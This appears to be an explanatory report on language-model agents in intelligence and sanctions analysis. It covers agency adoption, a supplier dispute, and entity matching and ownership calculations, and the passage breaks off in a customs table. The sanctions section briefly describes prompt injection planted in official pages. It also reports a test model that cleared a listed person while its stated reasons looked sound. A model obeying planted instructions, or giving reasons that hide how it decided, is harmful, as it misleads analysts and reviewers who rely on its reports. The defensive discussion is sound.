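# Language Model Agents in Government Intelligence and Policy Analysis

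## What do government analysts do, and what is a language model agent?

Governments employ analysts to study foreign politics, economies and armed forces and explain them to decision-makers. Some work in intelligence agencies and draw on secret reporting. Others work in foreign ministries, finance ministries and central banks. Britain has more than 1,700 intelligence analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have begun to give such analysts language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. More recently, governments have turned to agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, choosing and using tools such as search, databases and code.

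Martin, a US counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*. A minister cannot sit in on another government's cabinet meeting or watch a missile site, so an intelligence service observes on the minister's behalf and works out what the observations mean. An analyst who hands part of that work to a model delegates it again.

### How a question becomes an assessment

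Suppose a foreign minister asks in January whether a neighbouring country's governing coalition will collapse before its budget vote in March. The analyst first clarifies whether "collapse" means that one party leaves or that the prime minister resigns, when the minister needs the answer, and which decision it will inform. Under the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, analysts refine the question with the "customer" (the person who asked it) and decide whether it needs an intelligence assessment at all, since a review of the press is sometimes enough. This stage is called tasking. In the United States, policymakers also set standing priorities, which guide what the agencies collect.

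The next step is collection. The US Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works* lists sources that include human sources, intercepted communications, satellite imagery and public information. This material is raw intelligence, meaning nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. Specialists translate broadcasts, decode messages and put reports into a form that analysts can search. For the coalition question, the material might include an embassy's account of lunch with a party official, an intercepted phone call, opinion polls and the parliamentary calendar. All-source analysis combines secret, public and commercial material into one assessment. If something is missing, the analyst asks the collectors to look for it.

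Lord Butler, who led the British review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, distinguished validation, analysis and assessment in *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004). Validation comes before anyone weighs a report's content. It involves checking whether each person in the chain quoted the informant correctly, whether the informant could know what he claims to know, and whether he wants money or is controlled by a hostile service. Analysis then assembles the reports into strands, such as a weapons programme or a diplomatic policy. Assessment involves making choices where the reports do not fit together, and Butler warned that analysts may select what reinforces their earlier conclusions. The JIO compares analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the picture while some pieces are missing.

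Analysts usually guard against treating an assumption as fact by writing down several explanations and testing each against the evidence. The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, gives Australia's Office of National Assessments as an example of what can happen otherwise. Between September 2002 and March 2003, the office became more certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, apparently because its analysts had treated this as fact from the start.

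The analyst then drafts the assessment, which typically opens with its main conclusions, called key judgments. Each usually includes a likelihood, such as "the coalition will probably survive the vote". British analysts also keep an audit trail of their sources and reasoning so that a colleague could repeat the work. Reviewers challenge the draft, and in the United States they check it against ICD 203, the directive that sets analytic standards. In Britain the most important drafts, usually written by the JIO, go to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where senior representatives from across government review and endorse them.

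An assessment that has passed review is called finished intelligence, as opposed to raw reporting. Decision-makers may receive it through a secure website or from a briefer who answers questions in person. The President's Daily Brief is the best-known American example. According to *What is Intelligence*, an archived American guide, the customers defined by law include the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments, senior commanders and Congress. Their reactions often start the process again.

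Real work is less orderly than this sequence. In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners who build AI-based intelligence teams argue that the sequence dates from a time when information was scarce. They point out that deciding which report to believe is analysis, whoever does it and at whatever stage. They would replace the periodic report with a continuously updated record of analysts' judgments, though they concede that their method does not yet have a long track record. The stages are still useful for describing which part of the work a model does, because translating an intercepted call and drafting a key judgment are very different tasks to delegate, even when the same software does both.

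### Assessment and recommendation

Intelligence analysts describe what is happening abroad, why, and what is likely to happen next, but leave the choice of response to others. Policy analysts compare the costs, risks and chances of success of a government's possible responses, and often recommend one. The examples below show how the two kinds of analyst would approach the same subject.

| Subject | A question for intelligence analysis | A question for policy analysis |
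|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Through which countries does the target import banned components, and how would it react to tighter controls? | Should the government sanction the middlemen, press the countries that host them, or leave the rules alone? |
| Economics | How long can a foreign central bank defend its currency? | Should the government offer a loan, attach conditions to one, or refuse? |
| Politics | Will the coalition fall before the budget vote? | Should the minister visit before the vote, wait, or open talks with the opposition? |

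In Britain, two parts of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, reflect the division. The National Security Secretariat coordinates security issues across departments, while the JIO produces independent assessments, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page. The Joint Intelligence Committee's remit covered international economic matters as well as defence and terrorism. Its members had to alert their ministers to any assessment that seemed to call for action, but the decision about that action was not part of the assessment. Political and economic specialists elsewhere also contribute, and the Institute for Government's *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* (2024) includes the Foreign Office's research analysts, the Treasury and the Bank of England in the wider assessment community. In the United States, the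 State Department and the Treasury each have their own intelligence office. The Treasury also administers most US sanctions, so people in one department can do the work in both columns of the table.

The boundary between analysis and policy is not always clear. The British framework expects its most expert analysts to explore the opportunities, costs and risks of a customer's options, but "without straying into policy". An estimate of how a government would react to new sanctions is one example. The boundary matters because customers may want support for a decision they already favour. The office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) therefore includes freedom from political influence in its common standards for analysts.

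The September 2002 dossier on Iraq is the standard warning against mixing assessment with advocacy. The British government wanted a public document it could use to argue its case, and the JIC took responsibility for the text. Butler concluded that publishing it in the committee's name had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, and he called for clearer lines between assessment and advocacy. A language model asked for an assessment will often add recommendations unless its instructions rule them out, and the person who checks the draft has to notice them.

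### From language model to agent

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until the model predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next in a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. To answer a question, the model predicts a fragment, adds that fragment to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

That basic procedure does not check whether the sentence is true. A model that has processed many diplomatic telegrams can therefore produce a convincing one that no embassy sent, with a date and reference number. A fluent statement with no basis in the model's sources or in fact is called a hallucination. It is hard to spot because it reads like the text around it.

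Retrieval reduces the problem. A search program looks through a collection, such as last month's embassy reporting, and gives the model the passages that best match the question, which the model uses to answer. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, credits retrieval with better answers and a lower risk of false inferences. Retrieval also lets a model work with reports that are secret or newer than its training data. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may miss the one report that contradicts the rest, or the model may misstate a passage it was given.

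Tool use extends the same idea from documents to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent repeats this exchange many times. It plans, calls a tool, processes the result, and chooses the next step until it has a finished product or reaches a limit its operators set.

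When the analyst asks a chatbot the coalition question, she gets a single two-paragraph reply that names the parties and calls a collapse unlikely. The chatbot bases this reply on its training and perhaps one search, and the analyst has to decide what to ask next.

An agent receives the whole task, such as assessing whether a coalition government will survive until March and giving sources. It might search the local press and find that a junior partner has threatened to leave over fuel subsidies. It then queries a database of parliamentary seats, calculates that the government would be four seats short of a majority without that partner, and searches again to learn whether an opposition party might abstain. It then drafts an assessment that includes how likely the coalition is to survive. The analyst receives the draft and, if the system keeps one, a log of the steps. She did not choose the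 searches or see the articles that the agent did not use.

In a team of agents, a coordinating agent divides the task. For example, one agent counts votes, another studies the budget, a third tracks party leaders' statements, and a fourth looks for flaws in the draft before the coordinator merges the results. The team can examine more material in the same time than a single agent. But if all four run on the same model, they may share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent analysts. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

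Each step from a chatbot to a team of agents moves the analyst further from the raw material. A contributor to Lawfare, an American national security site, pointed out that a system may select, rank or frame information wrongly before the analyst sees the underlying sources. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such errors harder to catch.

### What sets this work apart

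Lawyers, bankers and journalists use the same models for research and drafting, but intelligence work differs from theirs most plainly in its sources. Foreign governments hide what analysts most want to know, and some plant falsehoods for them to find. Honest reports can also be distorted before they reach the analyst. In 2002 the JIC relied on reports about mobile laboratories for making biological agents in Iraq. Butler found that Britain's foreign intelligence service, SIS, had lacked direct access to the source. Had the source been reported correctly, the main evidence for the judgment that Iraq held recently produced stocks would not have existed. A model that summarised those reports perfectly would have repeated the error, because the reports already misstated what the source had said.

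Agencies keep such reporting on classified networks, separate from the public internet. A model has to run inside these networks, where an agent can use only the tools and files available there. Each analyst may open only certain files, and an agent that searches for her has to respect the same limits. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the CIA had put generative AI on its top secret systems by April 2025. Outsiders can seldom see how well such systems perform, so public debate depends on tests with unclassified material.

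Many of the questions also have no answer that anyone can look up later. Analysts will know by March whether the coalition has survived, but people may dispute the reasons for decades. Butler could say only that it was "a matter of judgement" how far the invasion of Iraq had influenced Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes in December 2003. More than a year after the invasion, he still thought it rash to claim that nobody would ever find Iraqi stocks of biological or chemical weapons. Even a clear outcome reveals little about a single forecast. An analyst who gave the coalition a 70 per cent chance of survival is not proved wrong if it falls. Checking such estimates requires recording many of them as they are made and comparing them with what happens.

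Finally, the reader usually cannot check the evidence. A minister sees the judgment and a few words about its basis, and depends on the drafter to convey the doubts. The 2002 dossier did not mention that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq would have needed substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The omission strengthened the impression of a nuclear programme. Summarising long documents is among the most common uses of language models, and a reader cannot tell from the summary alone that a caveat has been dropped. The reader also cannot always judge the AI system. In British research summarised by techUK (2024), a technology trade association, decision-makers' technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and they trusted AI-enriched intelligence more when non-AI sources supported it.

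People in the profession disagree about how a model affects this chain of trust. Ellis sees AI as a faster tool, one he expects to help draft key judgments but that "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that AI helps form the judgment, because it shapes how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion.

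## Which governments use these systems, and for what?

In a speech on 9 April 2026, Ellis described things the CIA had already done, things it was still testing, and things he expected within a decade. Public claims about other agencies also need to be sorted by stage. Here "announced" means that officials have said a system is coming, "piloted" means that a limited group has tried it, and "in routine use" means that staff rely on it in ordinary work. Nearly all the evidence comes from officials, who want their agencies to look modern, or from journalists reporting what officials told them.

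### The CIA

Ellis said in a speech that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One. Politico's account, reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), describes these as tests and mentions translation and processing large datasets. The total does not show how many projects reached analysts or how many used language models.

Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans contributed. Politico called the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) ruled out any human involvement. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, published by the think tank that hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted". No public source establishes whether an agent searched, weighed the evidence and wrote the text alone, or a chatbot tidied an analyst's draft.

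The report's subject, length and model are not public, and it is not known whether anyone reviewed it or it reached a decision-maker. A blog post by someone who heard the speech, published by LegalTech Monitor (2026), attributes the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. No other account confirms this. If the post is right, the model may have written up raw reporting, which is a much smaller step than producing finished intelligence.

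The "coworkers" that Ellis promised have only been announced. He expects all the agency's analytic platforms to include a classified form of generative AI "within the next couple of years". It would help with key judgments, test conclusions, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to examine. The teams of agents are to come later, and Ellis gave no intermediate steps by which outsiders could measure progress towards them.

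One older tool, Osiris, is in routine use. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's technology chief, confirmed in an interview with Fortune (2024) that the agency had built it for the whole US intelligence community. Osiris writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material, and analysts can ask it questions through a chatbot. Mulchandani would not say at the time whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. He told reporters in a second article carried by Fortune (2024) that analysts had to be able to show "with absolute certainty where the information comes from".

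By the summer of 2026 the CIA's leaders were putting more weight on speed. Director John Ratcliffe told technology companies on 30 June that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and that no approach was free of risk. His prepared text, published as the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), is mostly about buying technology. Acquiring a new system for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. Ratcliffe wants to complete most purchases within six months. He said that only people can decide which path to follow. He did not describe how the agency would notice that an experiment in analysis had gone wrong.

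### Other American agencies

According to SCSP, technical specialists at US Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, work beside intelligence staff and can deploy AI tools in as little as three months. These tools include ChatDIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chatbot. SCSP does not record how many analysts use ChatDIA or which intelligence products they use it for. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, is writing common standards meant to speed up AI adoption. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* describes this mainly as a cybersecurity effort.

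The fullest usage figures come from the State Department. Its chatbot, StateChat, began with 150 testers, grew to 8,000 users in a five-month trial and had more than 62,000 by June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The department has cleared it for sensitive but unclassified material, which includes much diplomatic correspondence but no secret intelligence. Staff use it for research and drafting, so intelligence analysts may be reading embassy political reporting that a model helped produce.

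StateChat is a chatbot, and the State Department has said more about its hopes for agents than about any it already uses. FedScoop reported that Amy Ritualo, a senior data and AI official there, described agents as an "executive assistant", and that Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, wanted them to "reduce administrative friction". These descriptions suggest office work more than political assessment. US civilian departments must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and FedScoop found that State's 2025 inventory does not explicitly list any agentic tool. The requirement exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so the inventories are least useful for learning about the places where analysts do most of this work.

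The Treasury has disclosed less about analysis. When it stopped using Anthropic's products in 2026, a spokesman told FedScoop that their most common use had been by roughly 100 engineers writing software. He did not describe a tool for sanctions investigators or economists. Brandon Daniels, who runs Exiger, a supply-chain software company that sells such tools, told the SCSP summit that tracking illicit goods with AI could return a billion dollars a month to the government. His projection is a vendor's estimate of revenue and does not measure how accurate the tools' findings are.

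The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial models, to its roughly three million staff and contractors in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. The site is a general-purpose assistant, and much of its use is administrative. For example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said a model could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026).

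### Britain and other countries

Semafor noted that Britain's SIS (MI6) was already using AI in 2024. That September, its chief and the CIA's director wrote jointly in the Financial Times that their services used generative AI to summarise material, generate ideas and pick out important information. They did not say the same of Britain's assessment bodies, the JIO and the JIC.

The British civil service has been more open about ordinary office tools. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into word processing, email and spreadsheets. Australia ran a similar trial earlier that year with about 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies. The European Commission has an in-house assistant, GPT@EC. In 2025 Canada's signals intelligence agency published a strategy for adopting AI. The users of these programmes include people who write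 about foreign affairs, but none of the programmes was designed to produce intelligence assessments.

The Guardian and the magazine +972 reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had trained a language model on large numbers of Palestinians' phone calls and messages in Arabic so that intelligence officers could ask it about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had deployed it.

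The evidence on China comes from outside the government. In 2025, Recorded Future, an American security company, studied patents, procurement notices and research papers and judged that the Chinese military had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tasks. These documents are better evidence of what an institution wants to buy or build than of what its analysts use each day.

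| System and user | Stage | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Osiris, US intelligence agencies | Routine use, on open sources | CIA's technology chief, in Fortune |
| AI "coworkers", CIA | Announced, for about 2028 | Ellis, in Simple News Channel |
| Teams of agents, CIA | Announced, within a decade | Ellis, in Defense One |
| ChatDIA, Indo-Pacific Command | Deployed, extent of use unknown | SCSP |
| StateChat, US State Department | Routine use | State Department, in ExecutiveGov |
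| Agents, US State Department | Announced | Officials, in FedScoop |
| Copilot, British and Australian civil services | Piloted in 2024 | The two governments |
| Unit 8200's model, Israel | In training in 2024, deployment unknown | The Guardian and +972 |
| Adapted models, Chinese military | Probably developed, extent of use unknown | Recorded Future |

### Dependence on suppliers

Most of the American tools run on models that a few companies own. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed how quickly an agency can lose access to a model.

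Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run lethal weapons autonomously. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the military with models for classified work. A formal order in March gave Pentagon offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

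The effects spread well beyond the military. The State Department, the Treasury and the federal housing agency all dropped Anthropic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department's StateChat moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, according to an internal document cited in Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). A diplomat who asked it about Syria would have been using a model trained before the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Retrieval can supply newer documents, but the internal document indicated that users would also have less data available, at least temporarily.

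The courts have since split. Anthropic sued in two places because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban in late March, but an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's exclusion in force. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies but not on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished a critic, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a threat, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her reasoning rested partly on the government's use of Mythos, another Anthropic model. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) noted that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly among the model's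 users.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude, but it did not restore the government-wide ban that Lin had blocked, and civilian agencies have continued to buy Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

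The CIA buys from several companies so that it doesn't depend on one. Ellis said in April that the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. The CIA already had this preference before the dispute. In 2024 Mulchandani said that it was trying all the major models and committing to none, partly because they kept overtaking one another. Having several suppliers protects an agency against losing one of them, but it helps less when an analyst's model changes overnight. The replacement may make different mistakes, and what the analyst has learned about when to distrust the old model may no longer apply. To switch safely, an agency therefore has to test each model in advance on the work its analysts do.

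### Reasons for adoption, and time saved

The reason officials give most often for using these systems is that there is too much to read. Mulchandani described the work as looking for "the needle in the needle stack", and speakers at the SCSP summit wanted AI to take over the sifting so that officers could spend more time on judgment. The second reason is speed. Richard Moore, the former head of MI6, told the summit that AI shortens the time between collecting information on a battlefield and acting on it. Speed helps most clearly in military operations, and matters less for a question about a coalition's prospects over two months.

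Nearly all the American statements refer to competition with China. Ellis said that China had been far behind the United States in technology five to ten years earlier but no longer was. An intelligence officer at Indo-Pacific Command argued that failing to adopt AI is riskier than adopting it. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, makes a related argument in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice because their customers' demands are changing faster than the agencies' methods. These arguments for moving quickly would hold even if nobody yet knew whether the tools improved assessments.

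Figures for time saved exist mainly for general office work. The State Department surveyed StateChat's users in August and September 2025 and received 2,706 usable responses. According to ExecutiveGov, 90 per cent of regular users reported saving time, by an average of 1.6 hours a week for each task. The Technology Modernization Fund, a US government fund that pays for such projects, estimates that users save an average of two hours a week each, and 20,000 hours a week in total across the main uses. Those last two figures are hard to reconcile, because two hours for each of 62,000 employees would be 124,000 hours a week, six times the stated total. Either the main uses are a small part of the whole, or the average describes only the keener users. Both the survey's and the fund's figures rely on users' own estimates.

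British officials in the 20,000-person Copilot trial estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade then evaluated its own 1,000-licence trial. Staff also reported saving time on written work, but the evaluation found no robust evidence that this had made the department more productive. When evaluators watched staff do set tasks, those who analysed spreadsheet data with Copilot were slower and less accurate than those who did it without.

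No agency named here has published a comparable measurement for intelligence analysis. Ratcliffe gave figures for purchasing but not for how long an analyst takes to reach a judgment. Michael offered the drop from 200 hours to five as an illustration at a public event, and he did not say how long staff would need to check the draft. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued at the SCSP summit that the true measure of success is whether the tools scale and how complete their coverage is. He also wanted analysts to experiment freely while keeping unrefined output away from policymakers, which means someone has to spend time refining it.

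## How does an agent carry out a sanctions, economic or political analysis?

An agent follows much the same steps whatever the subject. It splits the question into parts, searches for material, extracts names and events, works out which records describe the same person or company, calculates, drafts, attaches sources and checks the result. The model does the reading and writing, while ordinary software runs the searches, stores the records and does the arithmetic. The steps are easiest to follow in sanctions work, because the law often gives a definite answer to compare with the agent's.

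Suppose a US official asks whether American companies may trade with B, a shipping firm that is not on any sanctions list. Newspapers link B to a businessman whom the US Treasury has blocked, which means Americans may not deal with him or his property.

### Planning and searching

The model begins by writing a plan, a list of smaller questions such as who owns B, who owns those owners, whether any of them is on a sanctions list, and whether shares have changed hands recently. Software saves the list and tracks which questions are unanswered. If the plan stops at B's registered owner, a holding company with a clean record, the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still clear a blocked firm. An official can read a ten-line plan in a minute, so checking for mistakes at this stage takes little time.

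Next the agent searches company registers, sanctions lists and the local press. If it finds that a holding company called A owns B, it then searches for A's owners. An empty result is harder to interpret, because the register may hold no record, spell the name differently or have failed to respond. A model that takes every empty result as proof that no other owner exists will sometimes be wrong. Software can at least report a failed connection as an error instead of an empty result.

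Some documents may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to change what a model does when it processes the document. In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions expects that somebody will eventually plant one in a biography on a government website. The organisation combines sanctions lists and registers of politicians into one public database, and it relies mainly on official pages and enforcement notices. This protects it against paid-for press articles, but not against an injection planted in an official page.

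### Extracting and matching names

The model then turns each document into records that software can store. A line in a share register becomes "A owns 50 per cent of B", with the date and the page it came from. Software can reject a record that lacks a date, or shareholdings that add up to more than 100 per cent, but it cannot detect that the model has recorded a planned sale as a completed one.

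The agent now has to decide which records describe the same person or company, a task known as entity matching. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are called Khalid Mehmood. They have different identity numbers and fathers, but the rule-based program that OpenSanctions used gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. The opposite mistake is also common. A program may take one man for several people because his name appears in Arabic, Cyrillic and Latin script.

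*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models match records, using samples from a collection of 755,540 pairs. On F1, a score that combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, a rule-based program scored 91.3 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 99.0 per cent. The program found nearly every true match, but about 15 per cent of its declared matches were wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for GPT-4o. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than a year after GPT-4o, missed about 8 per cent of the true matches.

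Most of the models' mistakes came from failing to recognise a name written in another script, or from treating a small error, such as a birth date one day out, as proof of two different people. The scores make the task look easier than it is, because a program that labelled every pair a match would have scored 87 per cent. A third of the pairs were matches that followed automatically from other matches.

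That test also began with pairs that a search program had already picked out as possible matches. In real work the agent has to find those candidates first, and a listed person whom the search misses never reaches the model. Huyut (2026) measured both stages in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, using 12,200 invented bank customers and the British and EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy matching, which looks for names with similar spelling, found every listed person whose name was written exactly as on the list, but only 69 per cent of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a search that represents names as numbers, so that related names lie close together even in different scripts, raised that figure to only 74 per cent.

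Huyut gave three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, the resulting alerts and a written policy for clearing them. The models wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent of the listed people whom fuzzy matching had found. A simple rule that compared birth dates seemed to do no better until Huyut traced all its misses to 21 customers whose dates had been generated wrongly. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody. One model treated small date errors as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another mistook typing errors for different names. The third often assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the person anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have seen nothing wrong.

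The models did save work by passing fewer innocent customers to human investigators, between 0.6 and 16.9 per 1,000, compared with 24.4 for the date rule, which could not distinguish a different surname from a different spelling. Huyut therefore suggests using software to compare the dates and the model to compare only the names, though the study did not test this. The models were of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger ones may miss fewer people.

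Speed is another reason to divide the work. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compared models with fuzzy matching on the names and addresses of organisations in ten countries. The larger models cut false alarms by 92 per cent and raised detection by 11 per cent, but they took more than 10,000 times as long. Sending only the uncertain cases to a model cut the running time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The paper left out personal names because they are difficult to transliterate, so its results are of little use for judging cases like Abdurrahman's.

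OpenSanctions now uses two models on its database. One proposes a decision on whether two records match, the other looks for evidence against that decision, and a person decides when they disagree. In one case, two records for a Chinese politician had the same name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The reviewing model flagged that one record placed him in the national legislature for Ningxia and the other for Gansu. Delegates represent a single province, so the pair went to a person. OpenSanctions has not given an error rate for this system.

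### Calculating ownership

Once the names are settled, the agent can return to B. The records show that the blocked businessman owns 50 per cent of A and A owns 50 per cent of B. People with no connection to him own the rest of both companies. A model asked for his stake in B may multiply the two shares, get 25 per cent and conclude that Americans are allowed to trade with B. That is his share of B's profits, but US sanctions law does not use that figure.

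Under the US Treasury's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together, according to *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), a joint guide by the American and British treasuries' sanctions offices, OFAC and OFSI. The businessman owns 50 per cent of A, so A is blocked. A owns 50 per cent of B, so B is blocked too.

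Suppose that he owns 25 per cent of each of two firms, D and E, and that each of them owns half of C. Multiplying the shares along each route gives 12.5 per cent, or 25 per cent in total, the same figure as for B. But C is not blocked by ownership. He owns less than half of D and of E, so neither firm is blocked, and no blocked person or firm directly owns any part of C. His two stakes also can't be added to reach 50 per cent, because they are in different companies. The Treasury's published answers to questions about the rule include both structures as examples and reach the same results.

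Software can apply the rule to a chain of any length:

1. Start with a list of all blocked persons.
2. For each company, add up the shares held by anyone on the list.
3. If the total is 50 per cent or more, add the company to the list.
4. Repeat until a full pass adds nobody.

If a second blocked person bought 25 per cent of D, the total for D would reach 50 per cent and D would join the list. On the next pass C would join it too, because D owns half of C.

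*LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems, many of which leave calculations to a query or program that the model writes. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still chooses the formula and can choose the wrong one. A program that multiplies the shares will run without an error message and report 25 per cent every time. It is safer for an agency to write the rule as a program once, test it on cases such as B and C, and give it to the agent as a tool.

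British law would treat the same companies differently. A sanctioned person owns a company only if he holds more than 50 per cent of the shares or voting rights, so exactly half is not enough, and OFSI, the British office, generally does not add together the holdings of different people. Britain also covers companies that a sanctioned person controls. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) gives two ways to establish control. The person may have the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or it may be reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose, get the company to act as he wished in most cases or in significant respects. Evidence that he has never used such power does not rule out control.

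The table assumes that votes follow shares.

| Who owns what | Under the US rule | Under the British test |
|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned person owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | A and B are blocked | A and B are covered only if he controls them |
| He owns 25% of D and 25% of E, which each own 50% of C | C is not blocked | C is covered only if he controls it |
| Two sanctioned people each own 25% of a firm | The firm is blocked | Generally not covered, unless they act together or one of them controls it |
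| He owns 10% of a firm and can appoint most of its board | The firm is not blocked by ownership | The firm is covered |

An agent cannot determine from a table of shareholdings alone whether a company meets the British control test. It can look for loans, family ties and directors who used to work for the sanctioned person, but somebody then has to judge what it is reasonable to expect. Companies also find this difficult. OFSI received 42 responses when it asked about the test. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that problems arise most often with Russian sanctions and with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. The government is considering a threshold of "50% or more" and adding holdings together, as the United States does. If it made these changes, an agency would have to update its program, and an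 analyst would need to know which version an older assessment had used.

### Drafting, attaching sources and checking

The model drafts the answer from the stored records. It might write that company B is blocked because A owns half of it and a blocked person owns half of A. Even when the calculation is right, the draft may omit that the share register is two years old, or report a newspaper's claim of a "link" as ownership.

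Sources are easiest to attach when the agent saves them with each record during the search. Software can then place the register page beside the sentence that uses it. If the model writes first and looks for a source afterwards, it may pick a document on the right subject that does not support the sentence. The commercial team writing in The Cipher Brief stores every item with its source, the system action that found it, and the analysts' decisions about it. The team does not rely on the model to explain its reasoning afterwards, because that explanation may not match how it reached the conclusion.

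Before the draft goes to the analyst, software can confirm that each link opens, that each quotation appears in the cited document and that the percentages match the calculation. A second model can compare each sentence with the passage cited for it. These checks cover only what the agent found, so they would not show that it never searched the register of the country where A's other shareholders are based.

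### Comparing customs figures

An economic question goes through the same steps, but the calculation usually produces a lead rather than an answer. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a sanctioned country is still getting machine bearings through its neighbour. Most trade appears twice in customs statistics, as the seller's export and as the buyer's import, so the agent can compare the two records. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

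| Bearings trade | Year before sanctions | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Producer reports exports to the sanctioned country | 100 | 10 |
| Producer reports exports to the neighbour | 10 | 80 |
| Neighbour reports imports from the producer | 11 | 20 |

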